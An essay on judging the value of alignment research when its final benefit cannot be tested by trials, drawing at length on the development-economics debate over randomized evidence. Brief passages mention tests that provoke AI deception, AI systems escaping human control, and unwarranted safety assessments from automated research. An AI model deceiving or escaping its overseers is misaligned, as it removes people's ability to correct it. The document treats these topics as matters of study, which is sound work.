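# Judging alignment research when its benefits cannot be shown by trials

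## What a trial compares, and why the final payoff of alignment research has no control group

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, including as those systems grow more capable. It is one branch of AI safety research, which also includes measuring what a model could help a criminal do and preparing institutions for failures. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) traces the worry behind it to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people had better be sure the purpose they give a machine is the one they really want. Definitions of alignment vary in scope. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of a May 2026 meeting of scientists, companies and governments, covers behaviour, goals and values, but notes that the current emphasis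 is on behaviour. Researchers can observe behaviour now, but the harm that motivates much of the work, an advanced AI system escaping human control and doing irreversible damage, has not happened and may never happen.

Alignment researchers produce several kinds of work. Some of it is training methods, which change how developers build a model. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose between a model's answers and developers train the model towards the kind that people prefer. Researchers also create tests for bad behaviour in existing models. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses an open-source tool called Petri in its own research to run models through long simulated scenarios designed to provoke failings such as deception. Other work is pure argument. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues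 (2026) argue that handing alignment research over to AI agents, a popular plan, could lead to a safety assessment that looks convincing but is badly wrong, even if no agent is trying to sabotage it.

AI companies, governments and philanthropies fund alignment research. The companies employ their own researchers, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have also pooled funds in the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The British government funds research through its AI Security Institute. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest philanthropic funder, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*.

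### The comparison inside a trial

To ask whether such work does any good is to ask what it causes, and statisticians have a standard way of writing that question down. Take a unit, which might be a patient, a pupil or a village, and a treatment that the unit may or may not receive. Call the outcome with the treatment Y(1) and the outcome without it Y(0). The causal effect on that unit is the difference:

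Y(1) − Y(0)

A pupil who spends a year in a new arithmetic class has a test score at the end, but nobody can observe the score the same pupil would have got in the ordinary class. That missing score is the counterfactual, the outcome that would have occurred without the intervention. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, used the arithmetic class as an example and called the inability to observe both outcomes the fundamental problem of causal inference.

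A randomized controlled trial (RCT) avoids the problem by estimating the average effect across a group instead of the effect on a single pupil. The researcher assigns the treatment at random and compares the average outcomes of the treated and untreated groups. The invented example below gives the scores that four pupils would get with and without a tutor.

| Pupil | Without tutor, Y(0) | With tutor, Y(1) | Effect |
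|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| B | 50 | 54 | 4 |
| C | 60 | 66 | 6 |
| D | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Average | 55 | 60 | 5 |

The mean of the last column, 5 points, is the average treatment effect. The researcher cannot see this table, because each pupil reveals only one of the two scores. Instead, the researcher draws two names from a hat, tutors those two pupils, and subtracts the other pair's average score from theirs. Six draws are possible. If A and D are drawn, the tutored pair averages 60 and the other pair averages 55, so the estimate is 5. Drawing B and C also gives 5, and the other four draws give −13, −2, 12 and 23. The average of the six estimates is 5, which equals the true average effect even though no pupil has shown both scores.

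Suppose instead that the pupils decide for themselves, and the two strongest, C and D, sign up. The estimate is then 23 every time, mostly because C and D were ahead to begin with. Drawing names removes that bias, but a single draw can still be inaccurate, and four of the six possible draws miss by 7 points or more. Larger trials are more accurate. With 400 pupils in the same proportions, half of them tutored, the typical error falls from about 11 points to about 1.

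The economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright explain in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* (2018) that this works with so few assumptions because the difference between two means is also the mean of the differences. Medians and percentiles lack this property, so a trial can show that pupils gained 5 points on average without showing how many gained nothing.

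*Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (Campbell and Stanley, 1963) separated two further questions that any such result raises, and gave them names still in use. Internal validity concerns whether the treatment made the difference in the cases studied. External validity concerns which other people, settings and measures the result holds for. Campbell and Stanley thought an experiment without internal validity was meaningless, and doubted that external validity could ever be fully settled. Much of the dispute among development economists over the past two decades has been about how much a sound trial in one place should count for in another.

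Holland also described a way to measure a treatment's effect without a large group. A laboratory scientist can prepare two samples so alike that they would respond identically to the treatment, treat one, and measure the difference between them. Or the scientist can compare a single sample with and without the treatment, as people do when they flick a switch to find out which lamp it controls. This works only if the lamp's response doesn't depend on when the switch is flicked and isn't changed by earlier flicks.

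### Why the final benefit escapes the method

Suppose the treatment is alignment research and the outcome is whether advanced AI does catastrophic harm. The unit is then the whole world, and there is only one. Holland's averaging needs a population that is large in some sense. Countries can't serve as its members, because researchers publish their methods for everyone, companies sell the same models across borders, and, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* points out, a malfunction that starts in one place can do harm anywhere. We also can't switch the research on and off like a light and compare the results. AI systems change so fast that the years before a piece of research are a poor guide to what the later years would have been like without it, and nobody can take a finding back once people have learned it.

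The outcome is also years away, and research done now has to protect models that nobody has built yet. In most sciences, people discover a wrong answer when they rely on it, and later work corrects it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers cannot safely find and correct errors this way. They cannot give a very capable system the chance to do serious harm and watch whether it does, so they use proxies, such as tests of honesty, and may learn that a verdict was too optimistic only after the system is in use.

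Even waiting for the outcome might reveal little about whether the research worked, because the harm may be a single event, and one yes or no carries very little information about probabilities. Suppose the research achieved something enormous and cut the chance of catastrophe from 10 percent to 5 percent. The world would then avoid catastrophe with probability 0.95, compared with 0.90 if the research had accomplished nothing. An observer who began undecided between these two possibilities, and then saw the world avoid catastrophe, could raise their confidence that the research had worked from 50 percent to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90), or about 51 percent. An ordinary trial, with a 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, would need around 430 worlds in each group.

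*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) starts from the same difficulty, that extinction cannot be the endpoint of an experiment, and proposes studying the steps on the way to it instead. Researchers can design studies to estimate, for example, how likely people are to detect a given dangerous behaviour in time and, if they do, how likely their intervention is to work. Estimating the probability of extinction from the results still requires assumptions about conditions that nobody has observed.

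The benefit of funding a project also depends on what other researchers would have done without it. Holland insisted that the effect of a cause is always relative to some other cause, and when a funder turns a project down, someone else usually answers the question eventually. If a company laboratory would have found the same method eight months later, the grant made the method available eight months sooner. That might be worth a great deal if a dangerous model arrives during those months, or it might be worth nothing. The funder never sees what the other laboratory would have done.

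People also disagree about whether the effect of alignment research is positive or negative. The worry that Bowkis and colleagues raise is partly about this, since research that produces unwarranted reassurance could lead a developer to release a system it would otherwise have held back. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) describes the field's premise, that aligning AI systems with human values will avert catastrophe, as a "contested belief". *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* discusses the argument that individually safe AI systems can still undermine institutions once companies deploy them at scale. A drug trial can show harm as easily as benefit, because harm appears as a negative difference in averages. Without a trial, the funder has to argue that the effect is positive as well as how large it is.

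### Four things a funder may want to judge

All of these obstacles concern the final benefit, which a funder rarely has to judge all at once. The funder may be deciding about a technique, a research project, a training programme or organisation, or the field as a whole. How much a comparison can help depends heavily on which of these is being judged.

An alignment technique can be tested against a control group. A trained model is a file that is easy to copy, so researchers can apply a method to one copy, leave another alone, and give both the same tests. The two copies are like Holland's pair of matched samples, but they match more closely than most laboratory samples do. Anthropic, for instance, used Claude as an automated researcher on ten kinds of alignment failure and scored each fix by the share of the gap to a perfect benchmark score that it closed. These scores ranged from 26 to 96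 percent across the ten. The best methods also did well on tests that Anthropic had kept out of the search for fixes, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

That is good evidence about test scores, but Anthropic grants that evaluations like Petri are only proxies for misalignment in the real world. Safety also requires a different kind of claim. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), most AI research tries to show what a system can do, while alignment research has to show what nobody can make it do, even under pressure. On that view, a score of 99.9 percent matters less than the 0.1 percent of cases that failed. A controlled comparison most easily measures an average treatment effect, which can be large even if the worst cases don't improve.

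A research project happens only once. The funder can see what the team produced with the grant, but not what it would have produced without the money, or what a rival would have produced. A funder can make comparisons only across many projects, for example by drawing lots among similarly promising proposals and later counting what the winners and losers published. That would give an average effect for the pool, but Holland cautions that when effects vary widely, the average may be irrelevant to the particular case someone cares about, however carefully it is estimated. If two grants in a hundred account for most of the value, the mean of the hundred is a poor guide to the next application.

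Training programmes give people who want to enter the field some weeks or months of teaching or supervised research. They are easier to study than projects because they admit many people and reject many more. The rejected applicants could serve as a comparison group, and a programme could even choose at random among applicants near the admission cutoff. The study would measure who is working on AI safety a year and a half later and who has published. It could show that a programme produces researchers, but not that the extra researchers make a catastrophe less likely. A research institute that takes in no applicants lacks even this comparison group, so evaluating it is like evaluating a single, longer project.

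Alignment research as a whole has no control group, because nobody can observe a world in which it never began. This has practical consequences. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a regulator who makes two promises about a company building frontier models, the most capable of their time. The regulator promises to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe and to cap how long safety rules may delay development. Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on how quickly safety research reduces the danger, and Gan observes that nobody has measured this in units of risk. Gan therefore uses an estimate based on the judgments of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. By that estimate, a company that put all its computing power into safety research would halve the danger every 2.9 months. The regulator could keep both promises only if the research is at least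 57 percent as productive as estimated, and no one can run the experiment that would show whether it is.

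## The argument over randomized evidence in development economics

Development economists also have questions that no experiment can settle, such as whether a country should fix its exchange rate. But their longest argument has been over whether, on questions that experiments can address, a randomized trial deserves more trust than every other kind of evidence. Both sides call the economists who favour trials randomistas. Three of them, Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and Michael Kremer, won the 2019 Nobel prize in economics for their experimental approach to reducing poverty. The argument is useful to anyone judging alignment research because it forced economists to work out what they lose without a trial and what they still lack with one.

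### The case for trials

The randomistas begin with selection, as when the two strongest pupils sign up for the tutor. Duflo and Kremer (2003), in *Use of Randomization in the Evaluation of Development Effectiveness*, point out that aid programmes generally select their participants. Agencies choose poorer or richer districts, staff screen applicants, and people decide whether to join. Economists usually have no reliable way to separate a programme's effect from differences that already existed between participants and everyone else.

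A study of flip charts in rural Kenya shows how large the error in nonrandomized comparisons can be. In *Retrospective vs. Prospective Analyses of School Inputs*, Glewwe, Kremer and colleagues (2004) first looked at schools that already had charts. Students there scored up to 20 percent of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores spread) higher in the subjects taught with charts, and allowing for the schools' other resources did not reduce the gap. The researchers then gave charts to half of a group of 178 schools and found no evidence that the charts helped. Banerjee, in *Making Aid Work*, suggests that motivated parents may have paid for the original charts and also made their children do their homework.

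Economists have statistical methods for dealing with selection, but Duflo and Kremer argue that these may contain large biases of unknown size. One common method compares the change over time in regions that adopted a policy with the change in regions that did not. Duflo and two colleagues tested it on imaginary laws. With about twenty years of data, the usual calculation gave a statistically significant effect for up to 45 percent of these laws, when chance alone should have produced one for about 5 percent.

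Banerjee complained that donors spent heavily without trying to find out what worked. The World Bank had published a sourcebook of recommended strategies against poverty, and Banerjee knew of a randomized evaluation for only one of them, school vouchers. The sourcebook's entry on village computer kiosks in India acknowledged that only a few kiosks had proved commercially viable, then mentioned the initiative's success.

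Four ways of raising school attendance all sounded sensible beforehand, but they differed so much in cost that choosing badly was expensive. By Banerjee's figures, getting one more child to attend primary school for a year cost $3.25 with deworming medicine, $35 with school meals, about $100 with free uniforms, and about $6,000 with Progresa, a Mexican programme that paid mothers whose children went to school. Progresa cost so much by this measure mainly because most of the mothers would have sent their children anyway. The comparison is a little unfair to Progresa, because cash also helps poor families in other ways.

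A trial can also convince people who distrust whoever ran it. When Mexico launched the cash-transfer programme Progresa in 1998, the government could not afford to cover all 50,000 possible communities at once, so officials began with 506 and chose half of them at random. Duflo and Kremer explain that part of the aim was to protect the programme if another party took power. Ravallion (2020), in *Should the Randomistas (Continue to) Rule?*, is mostly critical of the movement but agrees that the results helped such payments spread to more than 50 countries. Ogden (2020) recounts in *RCTs in Development Economics, Their Critics and Their Evolution* that the economist David McKenzie ran a trial with small businesses in Sri Lanka because people had not believed his non-experimental findings from Mexico.

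Researchers had already run dozens of randomized trials in poor countries between the 1960s and the early 1980s, so these arguments don't explain why trials took over only later. *The rise of randomized controlled trials (RCTs) in international development in historical perspective* (de Souza Leão and Eyal, 2019) attributes the difference to the researchers' allies. The early researchers depended on governments and official aid agencies, which found it politically hard to withhold help from a control group, often for years. From the late 1990s, new foundations such as the Gates Foundation wanted measurable results and distrusted the established aid experts, while young economists wanted findings that would withstand their colleagues' criticism. The foundations paid for research centres, above all J-PAL, which Banerjee, Duflo and Sendhil Mullainathan founded at the Massachusetts Institute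 of Technology in 2003. The economists worked mostly with charities and companies, which aren't expected to serve everyone, and they tested smaller interventions. Of the recent interventions that de Souza Leão and Eyal sampled, 53 percent lasted a month or less, compared with 5 percent of the earlier ones.

The success of randomized trials also led to official rankings of evidence. The economist Guido Imbens wrote in 2010 that randomized experiments belong "at the very top" of the hierarchy. The US Department of Education reserved the label "strong evidence of effectiveness" for findings from a well-run trial, as Deaton and Cartwright noted. By that rule, no evidence about the final benefit of alignment research could count as strong, however good the reasoning behind it, so it matters whether the ranking is right.

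### Chance errors in a single trial

Deaton and Cartwright think the ranking is wrong, and their objection begins with a simple sum. In any trial, the difference between the two groups' average outcomes has two parts:

difference in averages = average effect on the treated + imbalance

The imbalance is the difference the groups would have shown if nobody had received the treatment. In the tutoring example, drawing the names of C and D gave an estimate of 23 points. The tutor had raised their scores by only 3 points on average, and the other 20 points were imbalance. Over many draws the imbalance averages out to zero, but the procedure doesn't limit how large it is in the one draw a researcher makes.

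Many people miss this distinction. Deaton and Cartwright quote a manual from the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank that claims to have "eliminated all observed and unobserved factors" that might otherwise explain a difference. Deaton (2019) points out that R. A. Fisher, the statistician who championed randomization in farm experiments, understood the distinction from the start. Ravallion gives an example from Denmark, where researchers randomly divided 860 elderly people into two groups, did nothing to either group for 18 months, and found a difference in death rates that chance would produce only about 3 times in 1,000.

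A larger trial is more likely to be balanced, but how large it needs to be depends on what else affects the outcome, and the appeal of randomizing was that researchers didn't need to know that. They can improve on a plain random draw, but only by using prior knowledge. For example, someone who had the four pupils' earlier marks could pair the weakest with the strongest, then toss a coin to decide whether A and D or B and C get the tutor. The estimate is then 5, the true average, whichever way the coin falls. Researchers often do something similar by sorting similar subjects into groups before drawing, or by drawing again when the groups look unbalanced.

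A single unusual subject can also decide a trial's result. Suppose 50 people with similar incomes apply for small business loans. One has a talent for business and would earn an extra $5,000 with a loan, while the other 49 would each lose $20, so the average effect is a gain of about $80. A researcher lends to 25 applicants chosen at random. If the talented applicant is among them, the estimated gain is about $181, but it isn't statistically significant because the borrowers' results vary so much. In the other half of possible draws, the talented applicant is in the control group and the scheme looks harmful, with an estimated loss of $20 that may well be significant because the borrowers' results hardly vary.

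Deaton and Cartwright simulated trials of this kind, drawing the subjects from a population in which the average effect was zero. Standard tests should give a false positive about 5 percent of the time, but they gave one in 14 percent of trials with 25 people in each group and 6 percent of trials with 500. Deaton and Cartwright also cite Alwyn Young's reanalysis of 53 papers based on trials. When Young used a method better suited to randomized data, 30 to 40 percent of the individual effects reported as significant were no longer significant.

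A lottery among grant applicants could have the same problem if one project produces most of the value, because the result would mostly depend on which group that project landed in. Deaton and Cartwright want researchers to combine trials with theory and other evidence, not to abandon them. They object to believing an estimate just because the groups were assigned at random.

### When a biased study comes closer to the truth

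Ravallion turns the argument into one about budgets. For the price of a small trial, a funder can often have a much larger observational study, in which researchers record who joined a programme and what happened to them, sometimes from data that already exist. One standard way to compare the two is by mean squared error, the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

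Bias is the error that would remain after averaging the estimates from endless repetitions of the study. Variance measures how much the estimate changes from one repetition to the next, and its square root is the standard error. The invented figures below are for a programme meant to raise test scores, with scores measured in standard deviations.

| Study | Bias | Standard error | Bias² | Variance | Mean squared error |
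|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized trial | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Large observational study | 0.05 | 0.014 | 0.0025 | 0.0002 | 0.0027 |

The observational study has about 50 times as many pupils as the trial, which is why its standard error is so small. Despite its bias, its estimate is typically off by about 0.05, while the trial's is off by about 0.10. It would remain the better choice on this measure with any bias up to about 0.099. In Ravallion's own example, the observational study has only twice the trial's sample, and its estimate falls within half a unit of the truth 34 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for the trial.

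The randomistas reply that nobody usually knows the size of the bias, which the example leaves out. Readers can use a trial's standard error to judge roughly how far off the estimate may be, but an observational study's standard error doesn't include the bias. If the programme in the table had no effect, researchers running the observational study would still find a statistically significant benefit about 95 percent of the time, and more data would only make them surer of it. The bias can also be much larger than 0.05. If the Kenyan trial by Glewwe and colleagues gave the right answer, the earlier comparison of schools was off by as much as 0.20. A bias that large gives a mean squared error of 0.04, four times the trial's.

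Ravallion concedes that economists know rather little about how large these biases tend to be, and wants more studies that apply both methods in the same setting. Even those comparisons need careful interpretation. In 1986 Robert LaLonde showed that observational studies of job training gave different results from a trial, and many economists blamed the observational methods. Deaton and Cartwright think it just as likely that the results differed because the observational studies covered different kinds of people from the trial.

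The value of randomizing also depends on who needs convincing. A researcher who has good prior knowledge and only wants to learn can deliberately choose an informative assignment. Deaton and Cartwright describe an imagined school administrator who believes that family background matters and school quality doesn't. The administrator would learn most by sending deprived children to the supposedly good schools and privileged children to the supposedly bad ones. That design wouldn't persuade anyone who started from different beliefs, so Banerjee and several colleagues recommend randomizing. Deaton and Cartwright answer that any agreement that randomizing produces may not last, since critics who dislike the result can still say that the groups were unbalanced.

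They add that a lottery isn't essential, as long as nobody can use hidden information to influence who gets the treatment. According to Banerjee, the Kenyan researchers listed their schools alphabetically within each district and division and gave charts to every other one. AI companies that test their own safety methods also face a distrustful audience, and an outsider has more reason to believe a result if the company couldn't choose which cases to test.

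### Seven criticisms and the changes in practice

Ogden sorts the criticisms of trials into seven groups. The table pairs each group with a reply from defenders of trials or a change in how they work.

| Ogden's name for it | The criticism | Reply or change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing magic | Trials can go wrong like other studies | Researchers register their plans in advance and share their data |
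| Black box | A trial can show that something worked without showing why | Newer trials compare versions of a programme to find the reason |
| External validity | The result may not hold elsewhere | It can still be a starting point for the next local experiment |
| Trivial significance | Trials suit small projects, while prosperity depends on national policy | Small gains matter when millions of people receive them |
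| Policy sausage | Politics makes policy, and outside studies rarely change it | Some trials have had influence, as Progresa's did |
| Ethical | Researchers should not experiment on poor people or withhold help from them | A lottery is fair when there is not enough for everyone |
| Too much | Trials take up too much money, time and talent | Only about 10 percent of development economics papers are trials, by a count that Ravallion cites |

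The replies to the first two are the best supported. Duflo, Glennerster and Kremer (2006) had argued in *Using Randomization in Development Economics Research* that randomizing partly counters publication bias, the tendency for striking results to be published more often than null ones. Ogden cites later evidence consistent with this. Abel Brodeur and colleagues found fewer signs of researchers hunting for significant results in papers based on trials than in papers using some other common methods, and Eva Vivalt found that the problem in trials had shrunk over time. Researchers have also become better at explaining trial results. In Uganda, for example, vocational training raised young people's incomes more than subsidies for on-the-job training did, and researchers traced the advantage to certificates that helped trainees move between employers. Ogden claims only that practice moved in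 the direction the critics wanted, not that they caused these changes.

The trivial-significance criticism is harder to answer because better trials don't remove it. In an early reply to Banerjee, Deaton observed that trials could evaluate only a fraction of aid projects, so a donor who insisted on them would give much less aid. A funder who applied the same rule to alignment research would still pay for training methods that researchers can test on copies of a model, but would have to drop most theoretical work, whatever its merits.

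Ogden's main example of influence is a trial of mosquito nets in Kenya by Jessica Cohen and Pascaline Dupas. They randomly assigned 16 public clinics to offer pregnant women nets at one of four prices, from nothing up to a tenth of full cost. Four more clinics had no cheap nets. More women took and used the nets when they were free. GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Ogden chaired, relied partly on this study when it directed $100 million to free nets. But Sachs, in *Trials and Tribulations*, denies that the trial caused free distribution. He had recommended free distribution since 2000, the United Nations adopted it in 2008, and aid programmes gave away around 400 million nets between 2004 and 2010, the year the study came out. Both accounts can be true, since GiveWell may have learned from the trial after the United Nations had decided. Ogden admits that no randomized evidence shows that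 the trial changed anyone's mind. The influence of an economist's trial is as hard to measure as that of a paper on alignment.

### The ethics of drawing lots

The four clinics without cheap nets raise a different objection. Researchers already knew that the nets prevent malaria, so it seems wrong to have withheld them for a comparison. Medical researchers faced this problem first, and Picchio (2025) traces their answer in *What role should equipoise play in experimental development economics?* Doctors owe their patients the best accepted treatment, so a doctor who believes that one treatment is better seems to wrong a patient by letting chance decide which one the patient gets. In 1974 Charles Fried proposed that doctors may randomize if they are genuinely uncertain which treatment is better, a state called equipoise. But few doctors are that evenly undecided, and a trial's first results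 could persuade them that one treatment is better. In 1987 Benjamin Freedman proposed a version that requires uncertainty in the profession as a whole. Individual doctors may have a preference as long as experts honestly disagree and the trial has a reasonable chance of reducing the disagreement.

Ravallion complains that development economists rarely apply this test. One large funder even favored proposed trials of treatments that already had highly promising evidence, where withholding the treatment is hardest to defend. Ravallion also criticizes an experiment in Delhi that offered people a reward for getting a driving licence quickly. Predictably, some of them bribed officials to get one, and nobody had seriously doubted that such corruption existed.

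The usual defence of assigning aid at random is that a lottery is fair when there isn't enough for everyone. Ravallion accepts this when nobody knows who would benefit most, but villagers often know who needs help even if the researcher doesn't. An alignment funder can more easily justify drawing lots among proposals it can't rank, because applicants don't have a claim to a grant comparable to a needy villager's claim to help.

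Picchio doubts that the medical rule fits economics. Economists are not their subjects' doctors, and they would look foolish if they claimed not to know whether a free mosquito net helps a pregnant woman. But they often don't know which policy works best. Picchio therefore prefers the philosopher Douglas MacKay's idea of policy equipoise. Under this idea, a government owes its citizens the best proven policy that it can afford and sustain, and it may randomize when experts genuinely disagree about which policy that is. Before the Kenyan trial, Sachs favoured free nets, while the economist William Easterly argued that people might value and use nets more if they paid something. Picchio concludes that the trial treated the women fairly. The argument is stronger for the 16 clinics with cheap or free nets than for the other four, since neither Sachs nor Easterly recommended giving women no subsidy.

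Trials run to satisfy sceptics can also lead to deaths. In the 1970s doctors developed a machine that puts oxygen into the blood of newborn babies whose lungs are failing. Deaton and Cartwright report that in early use it cut the death rate from 80 percent to 20 percent. Its inventors still felt obliged to run a randomized trial, which they designed to assign more babies to whichever treatment was doing better. The one baby who received conventional care died, and the 11 who received the new treatment lived. Other doctors still wanted a standard trial. In that trial, four of the ten babies who received conventional care died, and all nine who received the new treatment survived.

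## Whether a result holds in another place, at another scale or with another implementer

A doctor who reads that a machine saved babies in one hospital can expect it to save babies in another, because newborn lungs work in much the same way everywhere. Schools, lenders and governments differ far more. A trial can convince an education official in India that smaller classes helped children in Tennessee, and the official may still not know whether they would help children in India. Campbell and Stanley called this question external validity. Most people who read a trial face it, because they want to act in a place the researchers didn't study.

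### A sound trial from elsewhere or a biased study from here

The official in India usually has some local evidence, though it is weaker than a trial. School records may show how pupils score in small and large classes. Economists can adjust that comparison for factors they observe, such as family income, but not for those they don't, such as parents' ambition. Pritchett and Sandefur (2013), in *Context Matters for Size*, asked whether a biased local estimate like this is a better guide than a trial from another country.

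A trial of remedial tutoring in India also shrank the classes of the pupils who weren't tutored, so it provides a check on estimates of the effect of class size. It implied that ten extra pupils in a class raised scores by 0.064 standard deviations, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. An ordinary comparison in the same Indian data gave an increase of 0.027, while the Tennessee experiment implied that ten extra pupils lowered scores by 0.27. If the Indian trial's estimate is correct for India, the ordinary comparison was off by about 0.04 and the Tennessee result by about 0.33. The squared errors are 0.0014 and 0.112.

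Pritchett and Sandefur made the same kind of comparison for four other sets of results, on class size, private schools and the effect of schooling on wages. The local estimate came closer every time. They call the exercise illustrative, since few studies report both kinds of estimate, and these four sets rely on statistical substitutes for a trial.

A little algebra explains how an unbiased trial can lose. Suppose that a programme's true effect varies from place to place around some average, with variance τ², and that a trial measures the effect in its own place with sampling variance σ². Anyone who borrows the result for another place can go wrong in three ways. The trial's location may differ from the average, the new location may differ from it too, and the trial has its own chance error. If these are independent, their variances add up:

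expected squared error of a borrowed trial = 2τ² + σ²

The result of a local observational study is applied in the same setting where the study was done, so its expected squared error is bias² + s², where s² is the study's sampling variance.

Take invented figures for test scores, with τ = 0.15 and σ = 0.05. The borrowed trial has an expected squared error of 0.0475, so it is typically off by about 0.22. A local study with a bias of 0.10 and s = 0.05 has an expected squared error of 0.0125 and is typically off by about 0.11. Enlarging the trial barely helps, since even an infinitely large one would be off by 0.21. (Pritchett and Sandefur's own formula counts τ² only once, which would be right if the trial's location were perfectly average.)

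Running the trial in more places helps more. The average of n trials has an expected squared error of τ² + (τ² + σ²)/n, so seven trials would bring the typical error down to 0.16. Adding more trials could never bring it below 0.15, because the new location would still differ from the average. In *Learning from Experiments When Context Matters*, Pritchett and Sandefur (2015) found a similar pattern in data on microcredit, migration and education. The advantage of local evidence shrank as researchers repeated the experiment elsewhere, but it didn't necessarily disappear. In their test using six microcredit trials, which offered small loans to poor households, local estimates always predicted the effect on business profits better, while the average of all six trials did slightly better for household consumption.

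In the invented example, the trial would be the better guide if the local bias were above 0.21, which is roughly how far off the early comparison of Kenyan schools with and without flip charts may have been. It would also be the better guide if τ were below about 0.07. So the choice depends on the size of local biases and the spread of true effects, and a single trial provides little information about either.

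### Copying the effect or copying the bias

A trial can help measure the bias in an ordinary comparison if the researchers make that comparison too. *"Rely (only) on the Rigorous Evidence" is Bad Advice* (Pritchett, 2023) gives the example of Tongans who applied to move to New Zealand. New Zealand chose among them by lottery, and researchers estimated that migrating multiplied a worker's wages by 3.63. An ordinary comparison of migrants with people who stayed in Tonga gave 4.83, which was too high by 1.2.

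Suppose officials in Guatemala want to know what their workers would gain by moving to the United States, and an ordinary comparison gives 3.2. If they use the Tongan trial and assume the effect is the same in Guatemala, they would raise their estimate to about 3.6. If they instead assume the ordinary comparison has the same bias as in Tonga, they would lower it to 2.0. For Bangladesh, where the ordinary comparison gives 5.5, assuming the same effect means lowering the estimate to 3.6. Assuming the same effect everywhere therefore implies that the ordinary comparison is too low in Guatemala and too high in Bangladesh, and the trial provides no evidence for that.

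Pritchett tested three methods of estimating two effects: the wage gain from moving to the United States from each of 42 countries, and the gain in mathematics scores from attending a private school in 29 national samples. The first method uses each country's ordinary estimate, the second uses the average of the more rigorous estimates for every country, and the third subtracts the average bias from each country's ordinary estimate. The table shows each method's typical error (the square root of the mean squared error).

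| Effect | Ordinary local estimate | Average of rigorous estimates | Local estimate minus average bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage in the United States as a multiple of the wage at home | 1.70 | 3.26 | 1.48 |
| Gain from private school, in standard deviations | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.10 |

The average predicts wage gains in individual countries poorly because the gains vary so much. By the rigorous estimates, a worker from Morocco would earn 1.7 times as much in the United States and a worker from Yemen 16 times as much. The ordinary estimates of this multiple were too high by only 0.84 on average.

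These figures favour the local estimates more than a real test might. Nobody has run trials in 42 countries, so Pritchett's rigorous estimates are the local estimates after a statistical correction, which assumes that the differences economists can't observe matter as much as those they can. Pritchett thinks that this overstates the bias, if anything. But if the assumption is wrong, the benchmark is wrong in the same direction as the estimates it is meant to check. The private-school result is also fragile. Without Morocco, the average does slightly better than the ordinary local estimates. *Let's Take the Con Out of Randomized Control Trials in Development* (Pritchett, 2021) put the average's error on private schools at three times that of the local estimates, a much wider gap than in the later paper.

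Pritchett conceded in 2021 that hardly anyone still claimed a programme has the same effect everywhere. Economists still disagree about how much effects vary.

### How much the effects really vary

Seven trials of microcredit gave seven different estimates, but they would have done so even if the loans had the same effect everywhere, because every trial has chance errors. Meager (2019), in *Understanding the Average Impact of Microcredit Expansions*, argues that critics such as Pritchett and Sandefur had mistaken some of this noise for real differences between places. To separate the two, Meager used a hierarchical model, which describes the results at two levels:

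estimate in a place = true effect in that place + sampling error

true effect in a place = average effect across places + local deviation

The trials' standard errors indicate how much the estimates should vary through sampling error alone. If the estimates vary little more than that, the local deviations must be small. The model also moves each trial's estimate towards the overall average, moving the noisiest estimates most. The weight on the average is σ²/(τ² + σ²), where σ is now that trial's standard error. Suppose one trial finds that loans raised profits by $40, with a standard error of $20, while the average effect is $7 and τ is $10. The weight on the average is 400/500, or 0.8, and the revised estimate for that place is about $14.

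Meager obtained the household data from all seven trials, in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Mongolia, Morocco and the Philippines. The lenders charged from 12 to 100 percent interest a year. Access to loans raised household business profits by about $7 a fortnight on average, compared with profits of about $95 in the control groups, though the effect could plausibly have been anything from a loss of $3 to a gain of $25. Averaging over six outcomes, Meager attributed about 60 percent of the variation in the estimated effects to sampling error. The control groups differed greatly from country to country, so the effects weren't similar merely because researchers had picked similar places.

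This matters a lot when choosing between local and borrowed evidence. Suppose the 0.15 in the earlier example were the spread of the published estimates, not of the true effects, and 60 percent of their variance were noise. Then τ would be about 0.09, and the average of seven trials would typically be off by 0.11, as much as the biased local study.

However, the 60 percent figure averages three ways of measuring the share of noise, and the conventional one gives between 20 and 50 percent, depending on the outcome. A large share can also come from imprecise trials rather than similar effects. Meager found that loans did almost nothing for the profits of households that had never run a business, while the effect on experienced households was larger and varied more between countries, so a lender in a town with many shopkeepers shouldn't expect the average result.

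Meager also warns that the conclusion may not extend to places where nobody could plausibly have run a trial. Morduch (2020), in *Why RCTs failed to answer the biggest questions about microcredit impact*, points out that the trials studied marginal customers and locations. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, for example, the borrowers were people the lender would normally have narrowly rejected. Seven such trials could agree and still provide little evidence about a lender's established customers.

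*How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?* (Vivalt, 2019) compared results across 20 types of programme, from deworming to rural electrification, using 635 evaluations, 474 of them randomized. For the typical combination of programme and outcome, someone using the existing studies to predict whether the next one would find a positive or negative effect would be right 67 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. The typical error in predicting the size of the effect was 2.15 times the average effect. Predictions of the effect's direction were right at least 90 percent of the time for only three combinations: bed nets and malaria, conditional cash transfers and school enrolment, and text-message reminders and attendance.

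Vivalt attributed only 9 percent of the variation to sampling error, which seems inconsistent with Meager's 60 percent. The figures differ partly because the two economists used different studies. Vivalt covered many more programmes, and some of the microcredit studies in that collection weren't randomized. The share due to sampling error also depends on how precise the studies are, so it doesn't directly measure how much effects vary.

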